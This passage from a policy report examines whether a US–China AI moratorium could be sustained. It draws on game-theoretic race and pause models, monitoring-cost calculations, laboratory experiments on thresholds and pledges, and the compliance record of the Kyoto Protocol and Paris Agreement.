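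The cancellation holds only if a state's own racing adds nothing to the risk. Suppose one racer brings a risk of 15 per cent in the simple game and a second raises it to q. Holding back against a racing rival still gives −23.5, while joining the race gives −100q, so joining is worse if q is above 23.5 per cent. A second racer may not add that much risk, but it plausibly would if competition makes both sides careless, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expected.

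Tan's result also applies only while each side expects the other to keep racing. He acknowledges that restraint is stable in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon when the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage, but says that the model describes the period before a race begins. A credible agreement could perhaps make restraint an option again. A warning shot might also help by convincing both governments that the risk was above the dividing line, though each would still need to believe that the other had reached the same conclusion.

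One of Tan's remedies is to share the winner's prize, which makes coming second less frightening. In the simple game, halving both V and L lowers the dividing line from about 9 to 5 per cent. Sharing would be hard to guarantee between states, since a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that continuously adjust how fast they develop AI, rather than choosing once whether to race or hold back. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading company's capability gets ahead of it. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

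The results depend on the hazard, roughly the chance per unit of time that racing causes a disaster. Let α be the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own capability, β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development. If the companies respond only to their current positions, lasting restraint is impossible when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and unconditional racing is no longer stable when it is above (1 − g)α. Between these two thresholds, the companies could end up either racing or restraining themselves, even though both prefer restraint.

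With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research is faster, with g = 0.9, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain because keeping to the pace of safety research then means giving up less growth.

A company that is ahead may have to slow down until its rival catches up, before both move at the same pace. Washington might find that condition hard to accept.

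Hidden progress also makes pacing harder. If a company learns about its rival's new models only after a delay, the rival can use the delay to build a lead that later punishment won't erase. When the hazard is between the two boundaries, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the first set of numbers, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, raising that hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 triples the longest delay at which pacing survives. If that hazard is above 1, pacing can survive any delay.

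This seems to contradict the 2016 finding that knowing a rival's progress is dangerous, but the two models differ in when competitors can act. In the 2016 model, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use information about rivals only to judge how reckless they must be to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what they learn, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. The usefulness of transparency therefore depends on whether there is still time to act on it.

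### How a pause could run out of time

Gan models a leader and a follower that agree to stop improving their AI systems for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower begins six months behind. If it secretly carried on while the leader stopped, it would need 12 months to catch up. Catching up would take longer than six months because, by Gan's calibration, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

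In Gan's main example, those 12 months are the response window, the time the leader has to discover the advance and restart its own programme. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma on the lake, cooperation could survive about fourteen years of undetected cheating.

The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips, which they may want for serving customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after two years each country has 16 times as much. He also assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. A secret programme launched at month 24 would therefore do its own research four times as fast as one launched at the start. The follower could then catch up in 5.7 months, even though neither country had advanced during the pause.

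To find out whether the countries would keep to the agreement, Gan gives each of them a payoff of

- 2.5 if both comply
- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other fails to respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

If inspectors catch one side cheating in time, the other side restarts and both get 1.0. If the chance of this is y, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2y on average, which equals the 2.5 from complying when y is about 32 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it, because a side that is caught gets 1.0 instead of 2.5.

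Inspectors must still catch the cheat within the window, however. If the window halves, they must find violations at twice the rate to keep the same chance of success, which costs twice as much in the model. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 minus 1.0), so it will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring. The table follows from Gan's results.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Monitoring cost needed to deter cheating | Payoff left after that cost |
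|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost of inspections reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months.

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last through month 31.8. This time the example stops because only about four months of the pause are left. The leader is due to restart before a cheating follower could catch up, so Gan's payoffs no longer apply. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin, because the required window would be 13.8 months and the follower needs only 12.

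Even while cooperation holds, this level of monitoring gives weak protection against a government that cheats anyway, because inspectors would miss the window 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country is willing to buy. Racing also remains a stable outcome throughout, so Gan shows only that cooperation is possible.

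### How much depends on the assumed numbers

Gan chose illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan recalculated the date under other assumptions, with these results.

| Change to the main example | Last month at which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| AI progress at full speed takes twice as long | 19.1 |
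| Both countries do the same safety research, with checks | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 per cent of control after a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

The last row is particularly worrying for a lasting agreement because a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, too quickly for affordable monitoring to deter it. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible again. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore be easier to start while China still has less compute.

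In Gan's model, cooperation can fail if a race is too dangerous or not dangerous enough. His main example puts the risk of catastrophe at 40 per cent if both countries race and 10 per cent if both comply. The scenario behind his calibration puts it at 80 per cent for a race and 2.3 per cent after a completed pause. In that scenario, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, because restarting would probably be fatal, so the follower would have no punishment to fear. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk of a race to 28 per cent, the threat is credible immediately, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only through month 0.1.

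Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is enough to decide the race. In his calibration, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the leader, but the leader would still reach the final level first, at month 39.6, even if it paused for the full 36 months. The follower's cheating would therefore not be decisive if only the final level mattered.

So 18.9 months is a poor guide to how long a real treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it holds whenever compute keeps growing and helps a secret programme. In this model, a treaty that froze each country's stock of AI chips would keep the follower's window at 12 months. But it would also prevent companies from adding the capacity they want for customers. Better training methods could still shorten the window, which is partly why the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research.

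Cheaper monitoring would also help. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI chips, propose attaching a secure processor to each chip that could provide verifiable information about how the chip had been used. Gan's model shows why the price of such a system matters as well as its accuracy, but the model leaves out the risk that inspections could expose military secrets.

### What each government would have to believe

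In the simple game, a government needs to think that the risk of catastrophe is above V/(V + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, about 9 per cent if it is ten times as bad, and about 1 per cent if it is a hundred times as bad.

Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent put at least a 10 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as a permanent loss of human control. Even a government that trusted the researchers could therefore find many of them on each side of the 9 per cent threshold.

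A government would also have to believe that a pause makes AI safer and doesn't merely postpone the danger. When the risk is 15 per cent, racing alone is worth −6.5. Suppose both states develop AI after the pause, with equal chances of winning, and the risk is then r. The agreement is worth −100r to each state, so it is better than racing alone only if r is below 6.5 per cent. Safety research during the pause must therefore cut the risk by more than half. A government that thought alignment research was hopeless would need a permanent ban, which is harder to sustain. If it thought the problem was nearly solved, it would see little reason to pause.

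Both governments would have to reach these conclusions, and each would have to believe that the other had. Roussel and colleagues see signs that concern is growing, including a 2023 poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This is weak evidence about what governments would give up, since signing a declaration or funding an institute requires little sacrifice compared with stopping the leading companies. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a blog post about the model from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, the team treats whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today as a separate question.

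Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can make a pause easier to sustain, because a government that doubts it can win gives up less by stopping. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, doubling the uncertainty parameter from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the outcome of the race less certain, and two evenly matched states could then sustain a mutual pause at a C of about 0.8 instead of 1.6.

A government gains least from a pause if it expects AI to be both decisive and easy to control. Trump's public position is close to this, since he has called fears about AI a hoax and his administration insists on keeping the American lead. The Chinese government's position is less clear, because it talks about keeping AI under human control but has not said what risk would make it stop.

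## Experiments on pledges, thresholds and public pressure

Economists can test in a laboratory whether people behave as these models predict. In a typical experiment, students sit at separate computers, make choices that affect one another's earnings, and keep the money they earn. Different groups play versions of the game, called treatments, that differ in one rule, so researchers can measure that rule's effect, which nobody can do with real treaties. But a student who might lose €15 is under very different pressures from a government, so the experiments are better evidence about which rules help than about how often states would cooperate.

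### A known target and a known risk

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost the rest of their money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the treatment.

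A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. In a group that pays nothing, each player keeps on average €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. Reaching the target therefore leaves players better off on average only at the highest risk. Even then, only five of the ten groups reached it, and the others narrowly missed. At 50 per cent, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10 per cent, none did.

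The groups that narrowly missed the target did worst, since they had paid almost the full amount and still probably lost everything. The players knew the danger and the target, but each had a reason to let the others make up the shortfall, and they could not discuss who would.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment that let players communicate, since governments can talk before they act, and varied what players knew about the danger. At the University of Magdeburg, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and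 pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

In the other treatments, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, or both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel set the uncertain values after everyone had contributed.

| What was uncertain | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
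|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. Both failures in the first treatment happened because a single player gave far less than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, groups pledged slightly more than when it was known, but contributed about half as much. With a known threshold, 98 per cent of players gave at least what they had pledged, whereas 82 per cent gave less than their pledge when only the threshold was uncertain. Players said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

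Uncertainty about the threshold turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. If the players know that the threshold is 150 chips and that nine of them will give 135 in total, the tenth can supply the missing 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15, so self-interest is enough reason to contribute. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no single chip decides the outcome. Each chip after the hundredth lowers the risk of that loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer, and earns the buyer another €0.05. A chip that costs €1 is therefore worth only €0.20 to its buyer, though it is worth €2 to the group.

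The narrower the range of possible thresholds, the more each chip reduces a player's expected loss. If the range spans R chips, one more chip reduces that loss by €15/R and costs the player a net €0.95, so cooperation can be stable only if R is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five treatments of 100 students each.

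| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the results from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and don't confirm them independently. The second and third rows are more informative. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, the six groups that did not reach complete safety still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. When it was between 140 and 160, every group suffered the loss.

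The scale of training at which AI becomes dangerous is much less certain than a threshold between 140 and 160, which is why Scher and colleagues set their limit low. A government considering one more training run could convince itself that the run was probably safe, and the benefits would be immediate. Researchers can't give reliable odds for where the danger lies, and players in laboratory games find it particularly hard to cooperate when they don't know the odds. A treaty can state an exact limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, but crossing it wouldn't automatically bring disaster, so the other parties would have to deter violations themselves.

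The small number of leading AI powers should help, though. Suppose the ten players merged into two blocs of five, and each bloc counted its members' gains together. A €1 chip would then return five times €0.20, or €1, to the bloc that bought it, so it would just pay for itself even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Two large powers could therefore tolerate much more uncertainty about the threshold than ten small ones, at least if breaking the agreement gave neither of them power over the other.

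*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that people in these experiments cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Better science might narrow the range of possible thresholds, but Barrett and Dannenberg warn in their 2014 paper that early signs of a climate tipping point may be wrong or come too late. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities have a similar weakness, because developers can run them only on models that are already trained.

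### Pledges, grades and payments

Under the Paris Agreement, countries review one another's pledges and progress. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether such reviews change behaviour by having 195 students play a similar game in groups of five. The players chose a group target, pledged individual amounts and then contributed in two stages. If a group gave 50 chips or fewer, each member was certain to lose €20. Above 50, the risk fell steadily to zero at 100. An expensive chip again cost €1 and was worth at most €0.45 to its buyer, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

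One treatment had no review. In the other three, players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

In all four treatments, average pledges fell short of the targets and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Reviews raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. Grading at the end had the largest effect, with players giving 19 per cent more than without a review and the average risk of the loss falling from 84 to 62 per cent. Nobody could respond to a grade by then, so if the effect was real, it must have come from the prospect of a bad grade. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and with only nine or ten groups per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect or exaggerated a small one.

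When players graded one another halfway through the game, they judged contributions and ignored pledges. In the final grades, a higher pledge made the grade worse for the same contribution. Players gave themselves an average final grade of 2.4 and received 3.6 from the others (lower is better). Governments reviewing their own compliance may be similarly generous to themselves.

Pledges also did little to predict which groups would succeed. The 11 groups that gave at least 75 chips had pledged 91 on average, but the six that gave 50 or fewer had pledged about 75. First-stage contributions differed more between the two sets of groups. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage as a free rider. The 11 successful groups had one free rider in total, while the six unsuccessful groups averaged 1.7 each. The other players saw the low contributions and cut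 their own in the second stage.

This suggests that parties to a moratorium should worry less about ambitious declarations than about whether each party takes visible early steps, such as opening a data centre to inspectors. Players in the experiment also saw exactly what everyone else had contributed. A moratorium could not guarantee this, because a state could train a model in secret and appear to cooperate until someone found out.

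### One rule or separate promises

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compares ways of negotiating. In the main experiments, people in groups of four had unequal amounts of money and benefited unequally from a common project. Players chose whether to join the negotiations and then how much to invest.

In the first design, each participant made an individual commitment, as countries do under Paris. In the second, participants had to agree unanimously on a list of each person's contribution. In the third, each participant proposed the same minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied to all. Some groups played with enforcement, where the rules forced people to invest at least what they had committed. In the other groups, people could invest less.

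| Design | Investment with enforcement, as a share of the best possible level | Investment without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 45% | 34% |
| Tailored list for the group | 48% | 34% |
| Uniform minimum | 83% | 52% |

A uniform minimum makes it safe to propose a high figure. If someone else proposes less, the lower figure applies to everybody, so no participant has to do more than the others. Individual commitments don't give a generous participant this protection. The tailored list does in principle, but only 43 per cent of those negotiations ended in agreement, because there were many possible lists and each person preferred one that required more of the others. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four players identical positions, equal shares became the obvious choice and the list did as well as the uniform rule.

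With enforcement, participation was similar in the three designs, at 82 to 88 per cent. These rates are more encouraging than the predictions of coalition models in which most countries stay out. The uniform rule did slightly better without enforcement than the other two designs did with it. But without enforcement, players under the uniform rule promised 78 per cent of the best level and delivered 52 per cent, so the rule did not remove the temptation to cheat.

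A single compute limit for all countries is a uniform rule in this sense, so the result supports it. It would also be simpler to agree on than a separate allowance for each country. But it would affect countries unequally, because a leader that stops may give up more than a follower. And if the lowest proposal applies to everyone, one reluctant government can make the rule nearly worthless. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge this problem for climate talks with 192 countries and suggest starting with a smaller club, as Nordhaus does.

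Their experiment imposed enforcement, whereas states would have to provide it themselves. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) tested making cooperation on trade depend on cooperation on a shared problem. They found that the link could help or hurt, depending on how much the players stood to gain from trade. In theory, even at best, players with such a link may settle on either a good or a bad outcome. A threat to cut trade can therefore leave states with neither the trade nor the agreement.

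### Shaming a government in front of its own voters

Foreign criticism might influence a government indirectly, by changing what its voters want. Tingley and Tomz tested this in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*. They asked national samples of Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25 per cent. They randomly varied how far the US government kept its pledge, whether other countries criticised it, which countries did so and how the government replied. Respondents then said whether they approved of the government's actions.

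Criticism moved opinion towards compliance, mainly when the government had made some progress but fallen short. It had little effect when the government had done nothing or had kept its pledge in full. Tingley and Tomz had expected this, reasoning that foreign criticism adds little when people already disapprove of a broken promise, but that people are more open to persuasion about a half-kept one. If the government apologised, the criticism lost much of its effect, but defiance did little to change opinion. Democrats and independents responded more than Republicans, and criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

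For an AI moratorium, this would make shaming most useful in doubtful cases, such as when a government admits inspectors to most of its data centres but delays access to one. A government that openly restarted large training runs would probably have decided already that it could bear the criticism. Secret training would not attract criticism until someone exposed it.

The same method has shown that joining an agreement can change public opinion. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) reports that Americans were much more supportive of policies to control emissions in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement, even though the commitments were voluntary. A weak first agreement on AI might therefore make later restrictions easier to defend at home. But respondents can approve of an imaginary policy without bearing its consequences, and a government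 also has to answer to companies and military advisers.

If shaming fails, the next step might be trade measures, but countries disagree about them. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act*, rich countries with strong institutions, particularly in Europe, were the most likely to consider trade measures linked to climate performance legitimate. Other countries saw them as less legitimate, less effective and a greater risk to cooperation.

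### Restraint when a rival may cheat

An agreement under which each side stops only if the other does needs citizens who support stopping when the other side stops and continuing when it doesn't. Tingley and Tomz (2014), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, found little enthusiasm in the United States and 25 other countries for limiting fossil fuel use if and only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to enforce cooperation by linking it to other issues, as Nordhaus's tariffs would link it to trade. A person might reject conditional limits because they want cuts whatever other countries do, or because they want no cuts at all, so the finding does not mean that most people would keep complying while others cheated.

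Conditional promises also seem to persuade foreigners less than unconditional ones. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten countries with high carbon emissions, in which only unconditional pledges increased foreign support for ambitious policies. This is a problem for a moratorium, because Washington or Beijing would most naturally offer to stop only if the other side stops. The result gives some support to the idea that the United States could start with domestic limits, though foreigners' support for cleaner energy may have little in common with a willingness to give up a military advantage.

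A country that cuts its emissions alone still reduces climate damage a little, but in the simple race game, a state is better off racing if its rival does. Voters who saw AI as this kind of race might support a moratorium and then demand that their government leave it at the first credible report of cheating.

Polls about the dangers of AI, such as the 2023 one cited by Roussel and colleagues, don't measure this. Someone could agree that AI poses risks to humanity and still want American companies to keep training larger models, out of fear that Chinese companies would. A better test would describe a treaty that also bound China, tell a random half of the respondents that intelligence agencies suspected China of breaking it, and then ask everyone whether they supported it. The difference between the two halves would show how much support depended on trust in China.

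Researchers could run the same survey in China with the roles reversed, but the answers would be harder to interpret. Respondents may hesitate to criticise official policy, and the Chinese leadership does not face competitive elections. Public pressure for compliance might therefore be much stronger in one country than in the other, and the government facing more pressure could be wary of relying on it to enforce an agreement.

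Wargames, in which officials or specialists play governments in an invented crisis, could add to experiments with students because their players know more about intelligence reports, military advice and domestic politics. However, the organisers write the scenario and usually run it only a few times, without a comparison group. Researchers can therefore use a wargame to find a way an AI agreement might break down, but not to estimate how likely that is.

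## How countries have behaved under Kyoto and Paris

Governments have been negotiating over greenhouse gases since the early 1990s and have tried two treaty designs. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding targets and a penalty for missing them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets every country choose its own target and has no penalty. Both were adopted under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty that also set up the annual climate conferences.

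### Kyoto's targets and its penalty

Kyoto set limits on the average annual emissions of 38 industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012, mostly as a percentage of their 1990 emissions. The European Union promised to cut emissions by 8 per cent and Japan by 6 per cent, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. Each country received allowances equal to its limit. If it emitted more, it could buy spare allowances from another country, or credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Developing countries, including China, had no limits.

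A panel called the enforcement branch judged whether countries had complied. If a country ended the period without enough allowances, the branch would deduct 1.3 tons from its allowance for the next period for every ton it was short. The country would also have to submit a plan for catching up, and it could not sell allowances in the meantime.

This penalty was weak because countries negotiated their own targets for the next period. A country that expected a deduction could insist on a larger allowance to offset it, or refuse a new target. The protocol also required an amendment to make penalties binding, and the parties never adopted one.

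The branch had more success with its power to suspend trading. It suspended several countries, including Bulgaria and Romania, for faults in their emissions records, and readmitted them after they fixed the faults. Both had surplus allowances to sell, so the suspension threatened them with an immediate loss, whereas the deduction would have come years later, and only if the country was still taking part.

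The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would set emissions limits for rich countries without new commitments for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) recounts that American politicians feared emissions caps would hold back their economy while China was free to burn coal. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

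Canada ratified Kyoto and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they rose well above that level instead. In December 2011 its government gave notice that it would withdraw, saying that staying in would mean spending about C$14 billion on credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. Countries then had until 2015 to settle their accounts, so Canada had left long before Kyoto's enforcement branch could have found it in breach.

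The penalty would also have been hard to enforce against countries that stayed in the protocol. Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, and the amendment that set the new targets took effect only on the period's last day.

### What Kyoto achieved

Despite this, every country that remained in Kyoto complied. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) checked the final accounts of the 36 countries that had participated fully. Nine had emitted more than their limits: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was only about 1 per cent of the annual emissions that Kyoto capped, and they covered it with allowances and credits. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tons a year less than their combined limit.

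Most of that surplus had nothing to do with climate policy. Soviet and Eastern European industry collapsed in the early 1990s, so countries whose limits were based on 1990 had many allowances they didn't need. Negotiators called these "hot air", and Shishlov and colleagues put them at 2.2 billion tons a year. Generous rules for counting forests and other land use added another 0.4 billion. By these figures, the two sources add up to slightly more than the whole surplus.

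Shishlov and colleagues point out that no single factor would have pushed the group over its limit. Without the hot air, a surplus of 0.2 billion tons a year would have remained. Including the United States and Canada would have cut the surplus by about 1 billion tons, to 1.4 billion. But both changes together would have produced a shortfall of about 0.8 billion tons. Kyoto's perfect compliance record therefore depends partly on the absence of two countries that would have struggled to comply.

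The accounts also can't show what emissions would have been without the treaty, so economists have tried to estimate this statistically. This is difficult mainly because countries with Kyoto targets differed from the rest in other ways, such as being richer and growing more slowly.

A 2016 study by Nicole Grunewald and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso matched countries that had Kyoto targets with similar countries that did not, followed both over time, and found that a target reduced emissions by about 7 per cent. In 2019, Nada Maamoun found a similar reduction by comparing countries that had targets with a weighted average of countries that did not, with the weights chosen to match the two groups' earlier emissions. But Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler, who applied a related method to the largest emitters one at a time, found little evidence of any effect.

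Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) used membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for a government's general willingness to accept international obligations. Joining the court should not itself affect emissions, so it can help separate the effect of a Kyoto target from a country's other reasons for emitting less. They too found that domestic emissions fell by about 7 per cent in countries with Kyoto targets. However, the emissions caused by what people in those countries consumed did not fall, because imports of carbon-intensive goods rose. If that is right, Kyoto moved some pollution abroad without reducing the world total. AI training could likewise move to countries outside a moratorium, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join theirs.

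### What Paris requires

Countries negotiated their Kyoto targets jointly, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* credits this freedom with attracting more than 190 parties.

The Paris Agreement's binding duties are mostly procedural. A party must submit a pledge, the NDC, every five years, and each one is supposed to go further than the last. It must also adopt domestic measures aimed at meeting its pledge, but it has no legal duty to meet it, because the pledge is worded as a contribution the party "intends to achieve". In the last hours of the Paris conference, American officials noticed that under the draft, rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. They insisted on "should", because a binding target might have needed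 the Senate's approval.

Parties must also report every two years on their emissions and on progress towards their pledges, though the poorest countries and small island states can report when they choose. Independent experts review these reports, and other governments can then question the country concerned. Every five years the parties assess their combined progress in a "global stocktake", which does not grade individual countries.

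The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee of twelve experts, which must work in a way that is "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case when a country fails to submit a pledge or a required report. It can then talk to the government, recommend a plan, or publish a finding that the document is missing. It may not judge whether a pledge is ambitious enough.

The hope was that governments would push each other to do more. That requires them to criticise one another, but Harvard International Review notes that they may hold back for fear of drawing attention to their own failures.

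### Late pledges and the emissions gap

Many countries have been slow to submit their latest pledges, which cover the years to 2035 and were due in 2025. By the end of September 2025, only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced one, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. Most had caught up by the end of August 2026, when recorded pledges covered 154 parties. A draft decision from this November's UN climate conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), put the figure at 167.

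The first transparency reports were due at the end of 2024, but nearly two years later only 140 parties had filed one. Those that had reported by October accounted for about 85 per cent of global emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). Most large emitters have therefore reported, which matters more than the number of countries. However, the reports cover 2020 to 2022, so even those filed on time appeared two years or more after the events they describe.

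Countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement fall far short of its goals, which are to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The 2026 edition of the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual *Emissions Gap Report* describes a path on which warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow it, the world would have to cut emissions from 2025 levels by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. Even if fully met, current pledges would cut them by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

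A separate UN study estimates that the pledges would leave emissions in 2035 only 6 per cent below their 2019 level, or 9 per cent if countries also met targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid. Limiting warming to 2°C would take a 37 per cent cut, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026). The study's estimate for the pledges is lower than UNEP's partly because it starts from 2019, when the world emitted less than in 2025.

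UNEP also estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 if governments only continue their present policies, and how much if they keep their pledges.

| Edition of the report | Warming under current policies | Warming if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The two columns moved closer together in 2026 mainly because UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculations with the country's current policies after the United States left the treaty. Apart from that, policies made little progress towards the pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Changes in method can also lower projected warming. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of that year's improvement to its own updated methods, and said the new pledges had "barely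 moved the needle".

If every country also met its long-term net-zero emissions target, warming would be about 2.1°C. Most of these targets are for around 2050, when few of the politicians who set them will still be in office.

Some countries chose pledges with little or no depth, which they could meet in full without much effort. China promised to cut emissions by at least 7 per cent by 2035, a target analysts consider easy. The pledges from Russia and Turkey looked less ambitious than their existing policies, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025).

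The longer-term trend is more encouraging. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to Dawn. Under current policies, it is heading for 2.8°C. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. In 2025 they were about the same as the year before, at 58.4 billion tons.

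It is hard to say how much of this Paris caused, because nobody can compare the world with a similar one without the agreement. Solar power has grown seven times faster since 2015 than forecasters expected, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). Falling costs and China's industrial policy explain much of that growth. The treaty may have helped by convincing investors that governments would keep favouring clean energy, but many investors would have bought cheap solar panels anyway.

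In a draft decision for COP31, November's conference in Antalya, Turkey, governments wrote that "the Paris Agreement is working". They were judging their own performance, like the students who graded themselves in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, and so had reason to be generous. They never adopted the text. The conference ran almost 50 hours past its scheduled close and ended without an overall agreement, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

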